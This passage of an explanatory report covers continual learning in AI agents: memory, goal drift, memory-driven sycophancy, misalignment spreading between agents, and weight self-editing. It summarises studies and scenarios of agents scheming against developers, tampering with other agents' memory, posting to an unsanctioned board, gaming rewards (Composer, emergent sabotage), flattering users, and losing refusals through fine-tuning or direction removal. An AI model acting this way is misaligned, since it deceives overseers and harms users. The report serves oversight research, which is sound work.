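| Activations | A bad entry affects one fork, and ordinary reading won't reveal it | A bad entry can spread widely before anyone knows what it contains |

Sharing memory is commercially attractive because once one coding agent works out how to fix a recurring fault, a thousand others don't have to work it out again. It also leaves an assessor with fewer forks to examine. But a mistake or a change in goals in one fork then spreads to others.

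Stored activations are harder to supervise than stored text. If an agent could read and write them without producing any text, it could carry a line of reasoning across many sessions, unseen by people who monitor its written reasoning. Some designs keep a clear link between the activations and the text they came from, which would make auditing easier.

Outsiders can sometimes infer which kind of memory a product uses. OpenAI improved ChatGPT's personalisation in April 2025 without fully explaining the mechanism. The pseudonymous writer Gwern concluded in an online discussion that it retrieved snippets of past conversations and added a written summary of the user. Users had noticed that ChatGPT either recalled a detail from another session or didn't, never "in between", whereas fine-tuning on each user's conversations would probably have produced vaguer recall. This inference is reasonable,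 but an assessor shouldn't have to rely on it.

### Why new beliefs might change an agent's goals

A distorted memory or a badly chosen skill could be an ordinary malfunction. Some safety researchers have a deeper worry that an agent could learn something true and useful and then pursue different goals because of it.

Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that an agent acts on its goals through its beliefs about the world, so a new belief can change how it applies a goal whose wording stays the same. He gives the example of a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. He also imagines an AI agent instructed to be helpful and harmless to people. If it concluded that some animals or AI systems are people and stored that conclusion in memory, it would apply the same instructions very differently.

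Most learning doesn't change an agent's goals. A note about which folder to put a report in, for example, just helps the agent do its job. Herd concedes this, but doubts that a developer could block the beliefs that change goals without also blocking useful ones. He also expects developers to give agents memory despite the risk, because an agent without it would be of limited use, like an employee who could never learn anything on the job. As of April 2025, he knew of no agent with the kind of self-directed long-term memory that concerned him, and he called the early signs of changing values in chatbots "noisy".

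An agent might also revise its objectives by thinking about them. Any agent with a large task has to judge whether each subgoal is worth pursuing, and it could start to question its main goals in the same way. If two instructions conflict, a situation is unlike anything in training, or the agent learns that one of its basic concepts doesn't fit the world, it might look for a simpler principle that covers its existing values. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this "value systematization". His standard example is somebody who starts with common-sense morality and ends up a utilitarian, judging every act by its effect on total welfare. A chatbot without memory loses such a conclusion when the session ends, but an agent with memory can save it and start from it next time.

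Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Reflecting on how to achieve a goal is clearly useful, but an agent can do that without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. Developers may also succeed in training agents that don't question their instructions. And revised values aren't always worse, since people have extended their moral concern to more groups through similar reasoning. But even a change for the better matters to someone who has to keep an assessment valid, because the evaluators didn't test it.

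*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that updates to an AI's long-term memory could make it scheme consistently against its developers, even if it was aligned at release or schemed only occasionally. A related Redwood scenario describes an AI called Agent-0, whose memory lets it learn about new research topics for months. Developers might check each modification against the same imperfect tests, and after enough modifications the agent could be misaligned and still pass. The scenario's author doesn't think this would always happen.

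### What agents learn from past successes

Herd proposed testing such ideas in simulations, without waiting for more capable agents. Shao and colleagues have since done two relevant experiments on memory.

In one experiment, researchers had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a standard set of software problems for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had learned. They then asked it to write harmful code with those strategies in its context. Without the strategies, the agent had refused 99.4% of the harmful requests and successfully fulfilled 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and successfully fulfilled 20.6%. It neither refused nor successfully completed the remaining quarter.

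The strategies came from ordinary programming work, so nobody had taught the agent to be harmful. One plausible explanation is that pages of advice on solving coding problems lead the agent to treat every request as another coding problem. The comparison was between an agent with the strategies and one with no memory, so it can't show whether the content of the strategies mattered or whether any long block of programming advice would have had a similar effect.

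The other experiment tested whether agents copy past successes when they shouldn't. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a history of actions and ratings, followed by a new request for which the previously successful action would be wrong. In one medical case, reassurance and deep breathing had succeeded before, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended deep breathing to a new user who had been shot.

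When given memories that the researchers had written to be misleading, agents made the unsafe choice 71.8% of the time, averaged over seven models. GPT-5 did best, and even strong models such as Claude Sonnet 4 failed in more than 60% of cases. None of the models made an unsafe choice without the memories. These figures measure how susceptible the models were to misleading memories, not how often such memories arise in practice.

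In a longer simulation, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with high ratings. Anyone who had assessed it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. A single simulation can't show that sudden changes are typical, but this one shows that an agent can become less safe after a period of stable behaviour.

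Shao and colleagues also tried telling agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and unsafe choices in the other experiment fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. These are large improvements for a short instruction in a prompt, but both agents were still much less safe than they were without memory.

### Goal drift over long tasks

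Context can also build up within a single long task. In *Technical Report*, an evaluation of goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, set each agent the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agents then received news articles and emails that encouraged the opposite goal without directly ordering them to change.

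The score compares each agent with the same model without pressure. If an agent normally puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares but only 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. With a prompt that simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that this was its only goal, brought the scores close to zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, were among those that drifted most under the simple prompt.

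In a harder version, agents had instructions to pursue profits temporarily and then switch to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini failed to switch properly after only 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep unsuitable shares they already held than to buy new ones.

Arike and colleagues then tested possible causes of the drift. When they filled the profit-seeking period with a single repeated token, the agent drifted little, so context length was probably not the cause. It drifted much more when they replaced its earlier replies with random strings. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

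Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They scored drift at each step as:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable investments − unsuitable investments) / total budget

An agent with three-quarters of its budget in suitable shares and a quarter in unsuitable ones scores 0.25. Under the original pressure, every newer model's score stayed at or very near zero for all 30 steps.

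The result changed when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini, a weaker agent that had already drifted. They received its entire record of the first 30 steps and continued for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered, and only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift in the longest version of the goal-switching test.

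Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in an agent's system prompt partway through a task and left its history in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A provider that corrects an agent's instructions therefore can't assume the agent will follow the new ones if its context is full of examples of the old behaviour.

This finding may not generalise beyond a toy stock market. In a simulated emergency department, most of the newer models recovered completely from the inherited record, though the task was simpler, which may have made the right action easier to see. Agents there were assigned to put insured patients first, and treating the sickest patients first counted as "drift", so the measure tracks obedience to an assigned goal, whether or not the goal is a good one. Both studies gave agents a choice between just two goals,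 and all the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are better evidence of how inherited drift works than of how often GPT-6 Astra would show it.

### Agreement with remembered users

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. A model can be sycophantic in its first conversation with a user, but memory gives it more of the user's views to agree with. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, tests whether models repeat a user's stored beliefs, flatter the user's self-image, or defer to a claimed expert who is plainly wrong. Its questions call for objective answers and put no pressure on the model, so any bias towards the user's views comes from memory. *OP-Bench* (2026) also tests for a failure in which a user refers to a past event that isn't in the memory store and the model agrees that it happened.

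Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement in *Recalling Too Well*. They generated conversations in which users express plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and moral questions, and tested five model families with three memory systems. Memory increased sycophancy in every combination. The rate was up to 40% higher than when the models had the conversations directly in their context.

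That comparison is useful because the models had access to what the user believed in both cases. The main cause seems to be how the memories were written. The memory systems saved short extracts from the user's side of the conversation, which kept the misconception but left out the context that corrected it. For example, a user might say that antibiotics cure colds, the assistant might explain that they don't, and the memory might record only that the user treats colds with antibiotics. Bensal and colleagues found that three simple changes to a memory system reduced sycophancy substantially without making it worse at recalling facts. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from what the systems save, which developers can fix without changing the model's weights.

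The effect of context also varies between models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles of users to more agreement in several models, but found that information about the user did not increase agreement in GPT-5.1. That model also resisted inherited goal drift best, which is weak evidence that training can make a model less sensitive to its context, though the two tests measure different things.

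A profile may need to be accurate to make a model more agreeable, or any description of a person may have the same effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a design that can distinguish these possibilities. A model answers the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of a very different person, each time without any earlier conversation.

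This makes it harder to describe a system as having a single disposition. The same model may be frank with a new user and flattering with one it has interacted with for a year. Evaluators who test it with an empty memory learn only how it treats new users.

### Can dispositions spread between agents?

A change in one agent's memory affects only the people who use that agent, unless other agents read what it writes. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that misalignment spreading between agents is the most plausible near-term way for an AI to persistently work against its developers.

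An AI might adopt a dangerous goal only in unusual circumstances, such as when somebody gives it a very ambitious task with real resources. Tests before release would probably miss this. An agent with an ambitious long-term goal has a reason to pass it on, because more agents working towards the goal make success more likely. It could do this by leaving text in a shared codebase or on the internet or, if it were capable enough, by tampering with other agents' memory files and system prompts. Agents might also pick up a tendency by continuing what they see in their context, without any agent intending to spread it.

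Redwood Research thinks this needs less skill than deceiving developers throughout training, since the AI can be genuinely harmless when they test it. It also thinks the danger is quite unlikely for current models, which aren't reliable or stealthy enough and plan poorly over long periods. Of the company reports it examined, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos explicitly discussed the possibility. Part of Anthropic's argument was that the model is poor at long-term planning, and that part will weaken as models improve.

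Redwood's main real-world example is a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, where public posts served as a kind of shared memory. The episode shows that a strange trait can spread among copies of a model in public use, but this trait was conspicuous, and the episode doesn't show a hidden goal spreading by design.

In a more controlled experiment, Menon and colleagues found that an agent that behaves well on its own can adopt another agent's drift just by reading its record. But the researchers gave the new agent the whole record, whereas a real agent would usually retrieve a few notes from a shared store. The record also came from the task the new agent was continuing, so a cautious reading is that agents tend to continue work in the direction it was already going.

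In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had shared messages on an unsanctioned board. This is evidence that agents can end up with a shared memory that doesn't appear in the description of the system that evaluators approved. A snapshot of each agent's own memory would not include it.

It is much weaker evidence that dispositions spread. Agents with the same weights and the same task may behave alike without influencing one another, and an agent can learn a useful fact from a message without changing what it tends to pursue. To show that a disposition had spread, researchers would have to compare agents that read the message board with otherwise identical agents that didn't, and check whether the difference persisted in new tasks after the agents lost access to the messages. If the difference disappeared, the board would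 still have been dangerous, but removing it would have been enough to stop the behaviour.

### The advantages of readable memory

Defenders of text-based memory can reasonably say that it is among the safer ways for a system to learn. People can read a text store, search it for alarming entries, delete harmful ones and limit how much an agent keeps, none of which they can yet do reliably with weights. A provider can also filter what an agent saves, which is easier than predicting what it might learn from everything it sees. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE* that a system shouldn't meet every need to learn by changing its weights. The next section considers whether memory can meet enough of those needs.

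The refund experiment supports this view. Shao and colleagues could trace a sudden change in behaviour to a particular episode because they could read the agent's history. If the change had been in the agent's weights, they might have known only that the agent had become worse.

But limiting the size of a memory doesn't limit its effects. Three rounds of notes cut a coding agent's refusals by 45 percentage points, and probably no single note would have looked alarming. Redwood also raises the possibility that agents could pass on tendencies through text that looks ordinary to a human reader. An agent whose acquired character is stored in a few files could reproduce it by copying those files to another agent, without stealing any weights. The experiment with the edited self-description suggests that deleting the obvious file may not be enough to reverse a change in behaviour. A later section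 covers how to restore an earlier memory safely.

Persistence may also help people find out what an agent values. The notes an agent saves over several months could be harder to fake than its answers in a short test, and an agent that remembers its past actions can give a fuller account of why it took them. The original goal-drift study provides some support for this. Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goals at the end of the simulation, and the agents that had drifted most were the most likely to state the wrong goal. However, those agents had no reason to hide anything, and an agent that knew people were reading its notes might be more careful about what it saves.

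## How weight updates from use change behaviour

A system that learns by updating its weights does not record what it learns in readable notes. The update changes θ in the expression P_θ(*d* | *c*) from the previous section, whereas memory changes the context *c*. A weight update can therefore affect every answer the model gives, including answers to people whose conversations it never learned from.

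### From a user's reaction to a changed weight

Suppose a coding assistant proposes a correction to a program and the user keeps it. A provider that learns from live use turns that reaction into a number, the reward, perhaps +1 for code that users keep and −1 for code they delete. A training program then adjusts the weights:

change in weights = step size × (reward − average reward) × ∇ log P_θ(output | context)

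The last term, the gradient, is the direction in which to move the weights to make that output more likely. The update moves the weights in that direction if the output earned more than the average reward, and in the opposite direction if it earned less. The step size keeps each move small. This is the simplest form of reinforcement learning, and commercial systems use more elaborate versions. The reward is the only term that depends on the user, so a correct answer and a merely pleasing one have the same effect if users like them equally.

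Weights can also change in other ways:

| Method | What the model learns from | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic fine-tuning | Feedback from weeks or months of use, which staff can select and clean | Until the next version |
| Reinforcement learning on live traffic | Users' reactions to the current model, often within hours | Each update builds on the last |
| Test-time training | A few examples of the task at hand | Usually until the model has answered |
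| Self-written training data | Notes or exercises that the model writes about new material | Until later training overwrites it |
| Direct editing | An AI model's own inspection and tests of the weights | Until someone reverses the edit |

Test-time training is the mildest of these. Mediafax's *Studiu MIT* describes an MIT method in which a model adjusts some of its weights using a small set of examples, gives its answer, and then returns to its original state. On difficult tasks such as IQ-style puzzles, this worked up to six times better than conventional learning from examples. It isn't continual learning, because the change doesn't last, but an evaluation of the model in its normal state doesn't cover the temporary version that produces the answer.

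*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents a more ambitious method, called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data. SEAL produced the first of the MIT puzzle results in the opening section. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes* describes its two loops step by step. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a "self-edit" (typically a list of things the passage implies) and trains a small adapter on it. In the outer loop, the researchers test the updated model on questions, keep the self-edits that improved its score, and train the model to write more like them. According to MIT News, the model can also set how fast it learns and how many rounds of training it does.

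A Qwen model with seven billion parameters answered about 33% of the questions correctly without access to the passage. Training it on the passage barely helped. Training it on notes it had learned to write through SEAL raised the score to 47%, slightly higher than training it on notes by GPT-4.1, a far more capable model.

SEAL's outer loop needs questions with known answers, which ordinary users don't supply. It also scores a self-edit only by the model's test results afterwards. If a self-edit made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, SEAL would keep it as long as the test results improved.

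### Why new learning damages old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different tasks depend on the same weights. Suppose a network has only two weights, *a* and *b*, both equal to 1. Its answer to an old question is *a* + *b*, which gives the correct answer, 2. Its answer to a new question is *a* alone, but the correct answer is 3. Training on the new question raises *a* to 3, which also changes the network's answer to the old question from 2 to 4.

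With *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, the network would answer both questions correctly. Training on the new question alone never reaches these values, because that question doesn't involve *b*, so training leaves *b* unchanged. If the developer mixes the old question into the training data, training will reach them.

Developers of large models use the same remedy, called replay. But a general-purpose model has an enormous number of "old questions", and a developer can replay only the ones it thinks of. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits one after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages.

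Continual updates are unattractive for a frontier provider because an update that makes a model slightly better at one customer's work could make it worse at Portuguese, arithmetic or refusing harmful requests. The provider would have to check all of these after every update, whereas with frozen weights it can check them once per version.

The amount of forgetting depends on the training method. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, for the same improvement on the new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting than training on examples written by others, because it keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. This may partly explain why Cursor can update Composer so often.

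### How refusals can wear away

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without anybody intending it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. Llama 2 then fulfilled 16.1% of harmful requests, up from 0.3%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 31.8%, up from 5.5%. These are old models, but Shao and colleagues, whose memory experiments the previous section covers, also found that newer models tended to become less safe after training on data they had generated themselves.

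Learning from users' approval, unlike this sort of forgetting, pushes a system steadily in one direction, towards fewer refusals, because most people who meet a refusal have honest reasons for asking and dislike being refused. The rare harm from helping a dishonest user doesn't lower the reward, since that user is also pleased with the answer and the victim never rates it.

A small calculation shows how gradual the change could be. Suppose a model refuses some type of borderline request with probability *p* = 0.6, and that the average reward is 0.8 when it helps and 0.2 when it refuses. If a single adjustable number (the log-odds of refusing) controls this tendency, the formula above gives, for each update:

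change in *p* = step size × *p*² × (1 − *p*)² × (0.2 − 0.8)

With an invented step size of 0.1, the refusal rate falls by about a third of a percentage point per update and reaches 30% after about 87 updates. At Cursor's fastest update pace, that would take 18 days. A test with 1,000 borderline requests has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a provider that compared each version only with the one before it would probably never notice the decline.

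When a system learns from use, the developer also no longer chooses its training situations. Before release, a developer can leave out tasks that reward lying and include many that reward honesty. After release, users supply the tasks, and some of these reward bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues (2026), for example, trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. Some developers also filter dangerous material out of a model's original training data, but a model that keeps learning might acquire it later. An attacker could feed it harmful examples one conversation at a time, which would be harder to spot than a harmful dataset uploaded all at once.

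Developers usually train a model to be honest and refuse harmful requests late in training, so that little follows that could weaken those behaviours. If the model then learns from use for a year, the additional training can weaken them.

Simulations suggest that weight updates from use can change how a model treats some users but not others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. The change would hardly show in an average over all users. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

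Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) call a similar pattern the "alignment tipping process" in a paper of that name. They put aligned agents in repeated situations where breaking a rule earned more reward than following it. The agents soon began to behave more like unaligned ones, and in groups, successful violations spread from one agent to others. Alignment training based on reinforcement learning gave only limited protection. Because the researchers designed the situations to reward misconduct, the experiments show that agents can change in this way but give little evidence of how often real jobs would cause it.

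### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

The best-known case in a real product involved periodic fine-tuning. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised poor ideas extravagantly, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

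OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains such updates with several reward signals, and this time it had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 80% of the total score, the honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If its share drops to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

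Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured user approval, which had contributed to the problem.

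The update also changed the use of memory and the training data, so user ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI thought that several changes that had looked beneficial individually might have done the damage in combination, and it didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. Still, the case shows that a model's disposition can change across a huge user base within days without any large change in capability. The damage was easy to undo because OpenAI had a complete earlier version and knew when the trouble began.

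### What Cursor's Composer learned to exploit

Composer gives a closer view of continual learning because Cursor updates it as often as every five hours. Besides the needless clarifying questions, Jackson and colleagues disclosed another case of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developer didn't intend. Cursor had been discarding interactions with invalid tool calls from its training data, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

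Both hacks exploited gaps in what Cursor penalised, and neither was dangerous. Jackson and colleagues argue that live users are a useful check on such behaviour because people who need working code will notice and complain when a model cheats, whereas cheating in a simulated task just earns a higher score. User complaints can catch broken tool calls but not flattery, which users may well reward. In the trial, GPT-4o's users liked the sycophantic version.

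Harmless hacks may also have wider effects on a model's dispositions. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in situations unrelated to the training. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. However, the researchers had deliberately told the model how to cheat, and they found training methods that largely prevented the wider effects. Cursor has reported nothing similar in Composer. The experiment is still a reason to treat a reward hack as a possible sign of a broader change, even after the developer has fixed the flaw that allowed it.

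### Frozen models go wrong too

Defenders of continual learning can point out that a model's performance can get worse even if its weights stay fixed. Laws change, software libraries drop old functions and doctors revise their guidance, while a frozen model keeps giving the old answer with the same confidence. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) tested language models on text written after their training data ended, and found that the models predicted it less well the later it was written. Making the models larger didn't solve the problem. A safety assessment can also go out of date without any change to the model if attackers discover a new way to get around its refusals.

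Weight updates from use can also correct a model's behaviour. If users discover that a model gives dangerous advice about mixing two medicines, a provider that updates the model every five hours could train it that same day to stop. Changing the system prompt would be quicker, but the model may not follow the new instruction in every conversation. A provider could also include some safety training in each update, so that the model keeps practising those lessons as it learns new ones.

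These are good arguments for updating models, but updating doesn't require a model to learn from whatever users reward. A provider can correct a model's medical advice with data that its own staff have checked. A system that can absorb a correction in an afternoon can also absorb a mistake just as fast. Nobody has shown that methods which are good at teaching a model new skills are equally good at maintaining its values.

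### Editing weights without training

In November 2026, two research groups reported changing a model's weights without training it. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT, describes how they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to repair Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model mentioned in the opening section. Qwen kept repeating itself, and 93% of its answers on a mathematics test reached the 32,768-token limit before they were finished. Astra had a Python workspace and could test its ideas on practice problems. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia. Astra's edit cut the share of unfinished answers by about two-thirds and raised Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, from 13.8% to 67.1%.

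Most of this improvement came from letting the model finish its answers, and Astra added no new mathematical knowledge. Astra did not significantly improve another small model, Gemma 3 270M. The Rio Times notes that Gemma rarely repeats itself, so there was no single fault for Astra to remove.

*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) later qualified this result, finding that Astra's edit rarely ended the loops within limits of about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer. The study also produced its own repair with ordinary gradient descent, using 7,111 of the model's answers and nine minutes on one chip. This repair changed 4,096 weights (140 in the smallest version), while Astra's changed 131,072. It also worked on different layers and in a different way. Two edits can therefore target the same fault but have little in common, and the number of weights an edit changes is a poor guide to how much it changes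 behaviour.

An AI system can also find a successful edit without understanding the network. It may simply have searched until a score went up, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns. Astra does have some ability to work with weights directly. In a single reply and without tools, it wrote a network of 20,486 weights that scored 517 at a version of the video game Breakout, according to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). A network with the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of conventional training.

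Yet *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that when the MIT group asked Astra which version of a small language model was sycophantic, Astra was right in none of four attempts from the weights alone. It succeeded with all three pairs of models when it could also inspect their attention, which shows the words a model draws on as it reads. An assessor who receives only a list of changed weights therefore shouldn't expect today's AI systems to explain reliably how the model's character has changed.

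Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, the University of Illinois preprint from the opening section, did without the stronger outside model. Their 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 received its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a Python workspace. It could run itself 20 times per session to test ideas. One of its edits used this operation:

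*W* ← *W* − 0.05 × *uu*ᵀ*W*

Here *W* is a matrix of weights that a layer uses to write its output. The vector *u* is a direction in the model's internal activations, which the model estimated by comparing 20 answers that finished with 20 that ran out of tokens. The edit removes 5% of the matrix's output along that direction. It raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every layer of a certain type, and reached 63.8%. It too reduced the number of unfinished answers.

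Each of Fan and colleagues' eight sessions started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another. Their statement that the model "only gets better" over the sessions makes the result sound more cumulative than it was. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions, and one of the three edits it submitted had no significant effect. The other two produced gains of 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points, which are very unlikely to be due to chance.

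The claim that this ability "emerges with scale" is weaker. The three smaller versions failed, but the largest also withdrew its edit under the token limit that all four shared. It succeeded only in sessions with a lower limit, which made tests faster and allowed more of them, and the smaller versions had no sessions with that limit.

The preprint also covers a repair task, in which the researchers used noise to overwrite part of one matrix in a copy of the model. The undamaged model, working on the damaged copy, found the faulty matrix and raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. It also altered 19 healthy matrices. Its change to the faulty matrix alone would have given 55.0%, so the unnecessary changes lowered accuracy by 22 points. The model's own tests had shown only that all the changes together improved on the damaged copy.

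Fan and colleagues recommend that a person approve every self-edited model after an evaluation "for safety as well as for the task". Their experiments measured accuracy and whether answers finished, but not safety. This gap matters because researchers have already used the same kind of operation to remove refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied a range of open chat models and found that one direction in each model largely controlled whether it refused. Removing that direction made the models comply with harmful requests. A model that can find the direction behind its loops might also find the one behind its refusals, particularly if users keep complaining that it refuses. Neither the MIT group nor the Illinois group reports testing this.

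### Is memory enough?

Whether regulators mostly face changes in memory or changes in weights depends partly on an unresolved technical dispute. Some researchers think text-based memory, longer contexts and better models will be enough. The pseudonymous writer HunterJay argues in *Prosaic Continual Learning* that methods whose results people can read could let AI systems do most office jobs. Much of what a new employee has to learn can be written down, such as who approves invoices or which tests to run before releasing code. RADE, the proposal by Abbas and colleagues to change weights only for needs that require it, fits this view.

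Others think that a system can't master a difficult subject by consulting notes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that open-ended scientific progress over long periods may be impossible without weight updates. If a model had been trained only on text from before 1930, most people who wanted useful ideas about modern biology from it would rather train it on modern biology than put a library of textbooks in its prompt. Current models handle large numbers of interdependent new ideas in context rather badly, and a person who has practised a skill doesn't look up each step. The SEAL result is consistent with this argument but doesn't settle it, because the model had to answer without the passage, which a model with a memory system could have looked up.

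For most users, storing memories as text is cheaper than updating weights. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Separate copies for 100,000 customers would need 20 million gigabytes of storage. Adapters a thousandth of the model's size would need 20,000 gigabytes, and text files of one megabyte each would need 100. A provider with one shared set of weights can also process many customers' requests together on the same chips, which is harder if every customer has different weights.

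When a model uses the same information often, training it into the weights can take less compute than rereading it. Suppose the model reads 10,000 tokens of memory at the start of every session. By the estimates used earlier, each reading takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, while training on the same text once takes 6 × 10¹⁵. Training would therefore use as much compute as three sessions of reading, or 300 if the model needed a hundred passes to learn the material. A busy company could have that many sessions in a day. The saving is smaller if the provider stores the results of reading the memory, and the provider must also pay to test the updated weights.

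Regulators will therefore probably meet far more systems that change through memory than through weight updates, at least for the next few years, because memory is cheap, already widespread and easy to sell to individuals. Weight updates will probably be concentrated in products like Composer, where many users share one frequently updated model, and in companies that can afford their own version. But each of these systems can change in ways that nobody can read, and a shared one can change for all its users at once.

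This forecast could fail if weight updates turn out to be much better for valuable work. Developers of open models might then release systems that learn without limits, and companies that had preferred readable memory would be under pressure to follow. A company might also keep such a system for its own research and sell customers only periodic snapshots, which would be ordinary frozen models.

Systems may also come to combine memory with weight updates. A system could keep notes during the day and train on the most useful ones at night, much as SEAL writes notes on a passage and then trains on them. The provider could inspect the notes before training, which would give it more control than if the system learned directly from live traffic. But after training, deleting a note would no longer remove what the model had learned from it.

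## How to test a system that keeps changing

To find out how a system's behaviour has changed, an assessor has to test it, test it again later and compare the results. Reading the system's notes or listing its changed weights usually isn't enough. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a memory store can change without any lasting effect on what an agent does.

### From a baseline to a comparison

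The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Save a baseline, meaning the snapshot that evaluators assessed, in a form they can still run.
2. Choose the dispositions to track, and write test prompts and scoring rules for each.
3. Choose which forks to test.
4. Run the tests on the baseline and on later snapshots under the same settings.
5. Compare the results for each disposition, allowing for chance.

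Testers should measure the baseline before the system starts learning. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance declined from the first turn of a conversation, so the early behaviour that detectors used as their reference already included part of the decline. The best detector had a detection rate of only 6.7%.

Comparing a year-old fork with the obvious baseline, a snapshot with an empty memory, mixes the effect of having any memory with the effect of what this fork has stored. A second baseline, a snapshot with a harmless memory of similar length, would help to separate the two.

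Keeping the original baseline makes slow drift easier to spot. But users want some behaviour to change, and Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn. A reasonable compromise is to keep the original baseline for behaviour that should stay the same, such as refusing to help with weapons, and update it for things the system should learn, such as a firm's writing style.

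Each disposition also needs a test for the opposite failure. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained open models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, and mixed in examples of safe behaviour to preserve the models' refusals. Training Mistral-7B directly on those examples cut its rate of harmful answers by an average of 51.1 percentage points compared with the original model. But its refusal rate for harmless requests that sounded dangerous also rose by 53.4 points, which a test for harmful answers alone would have missed.

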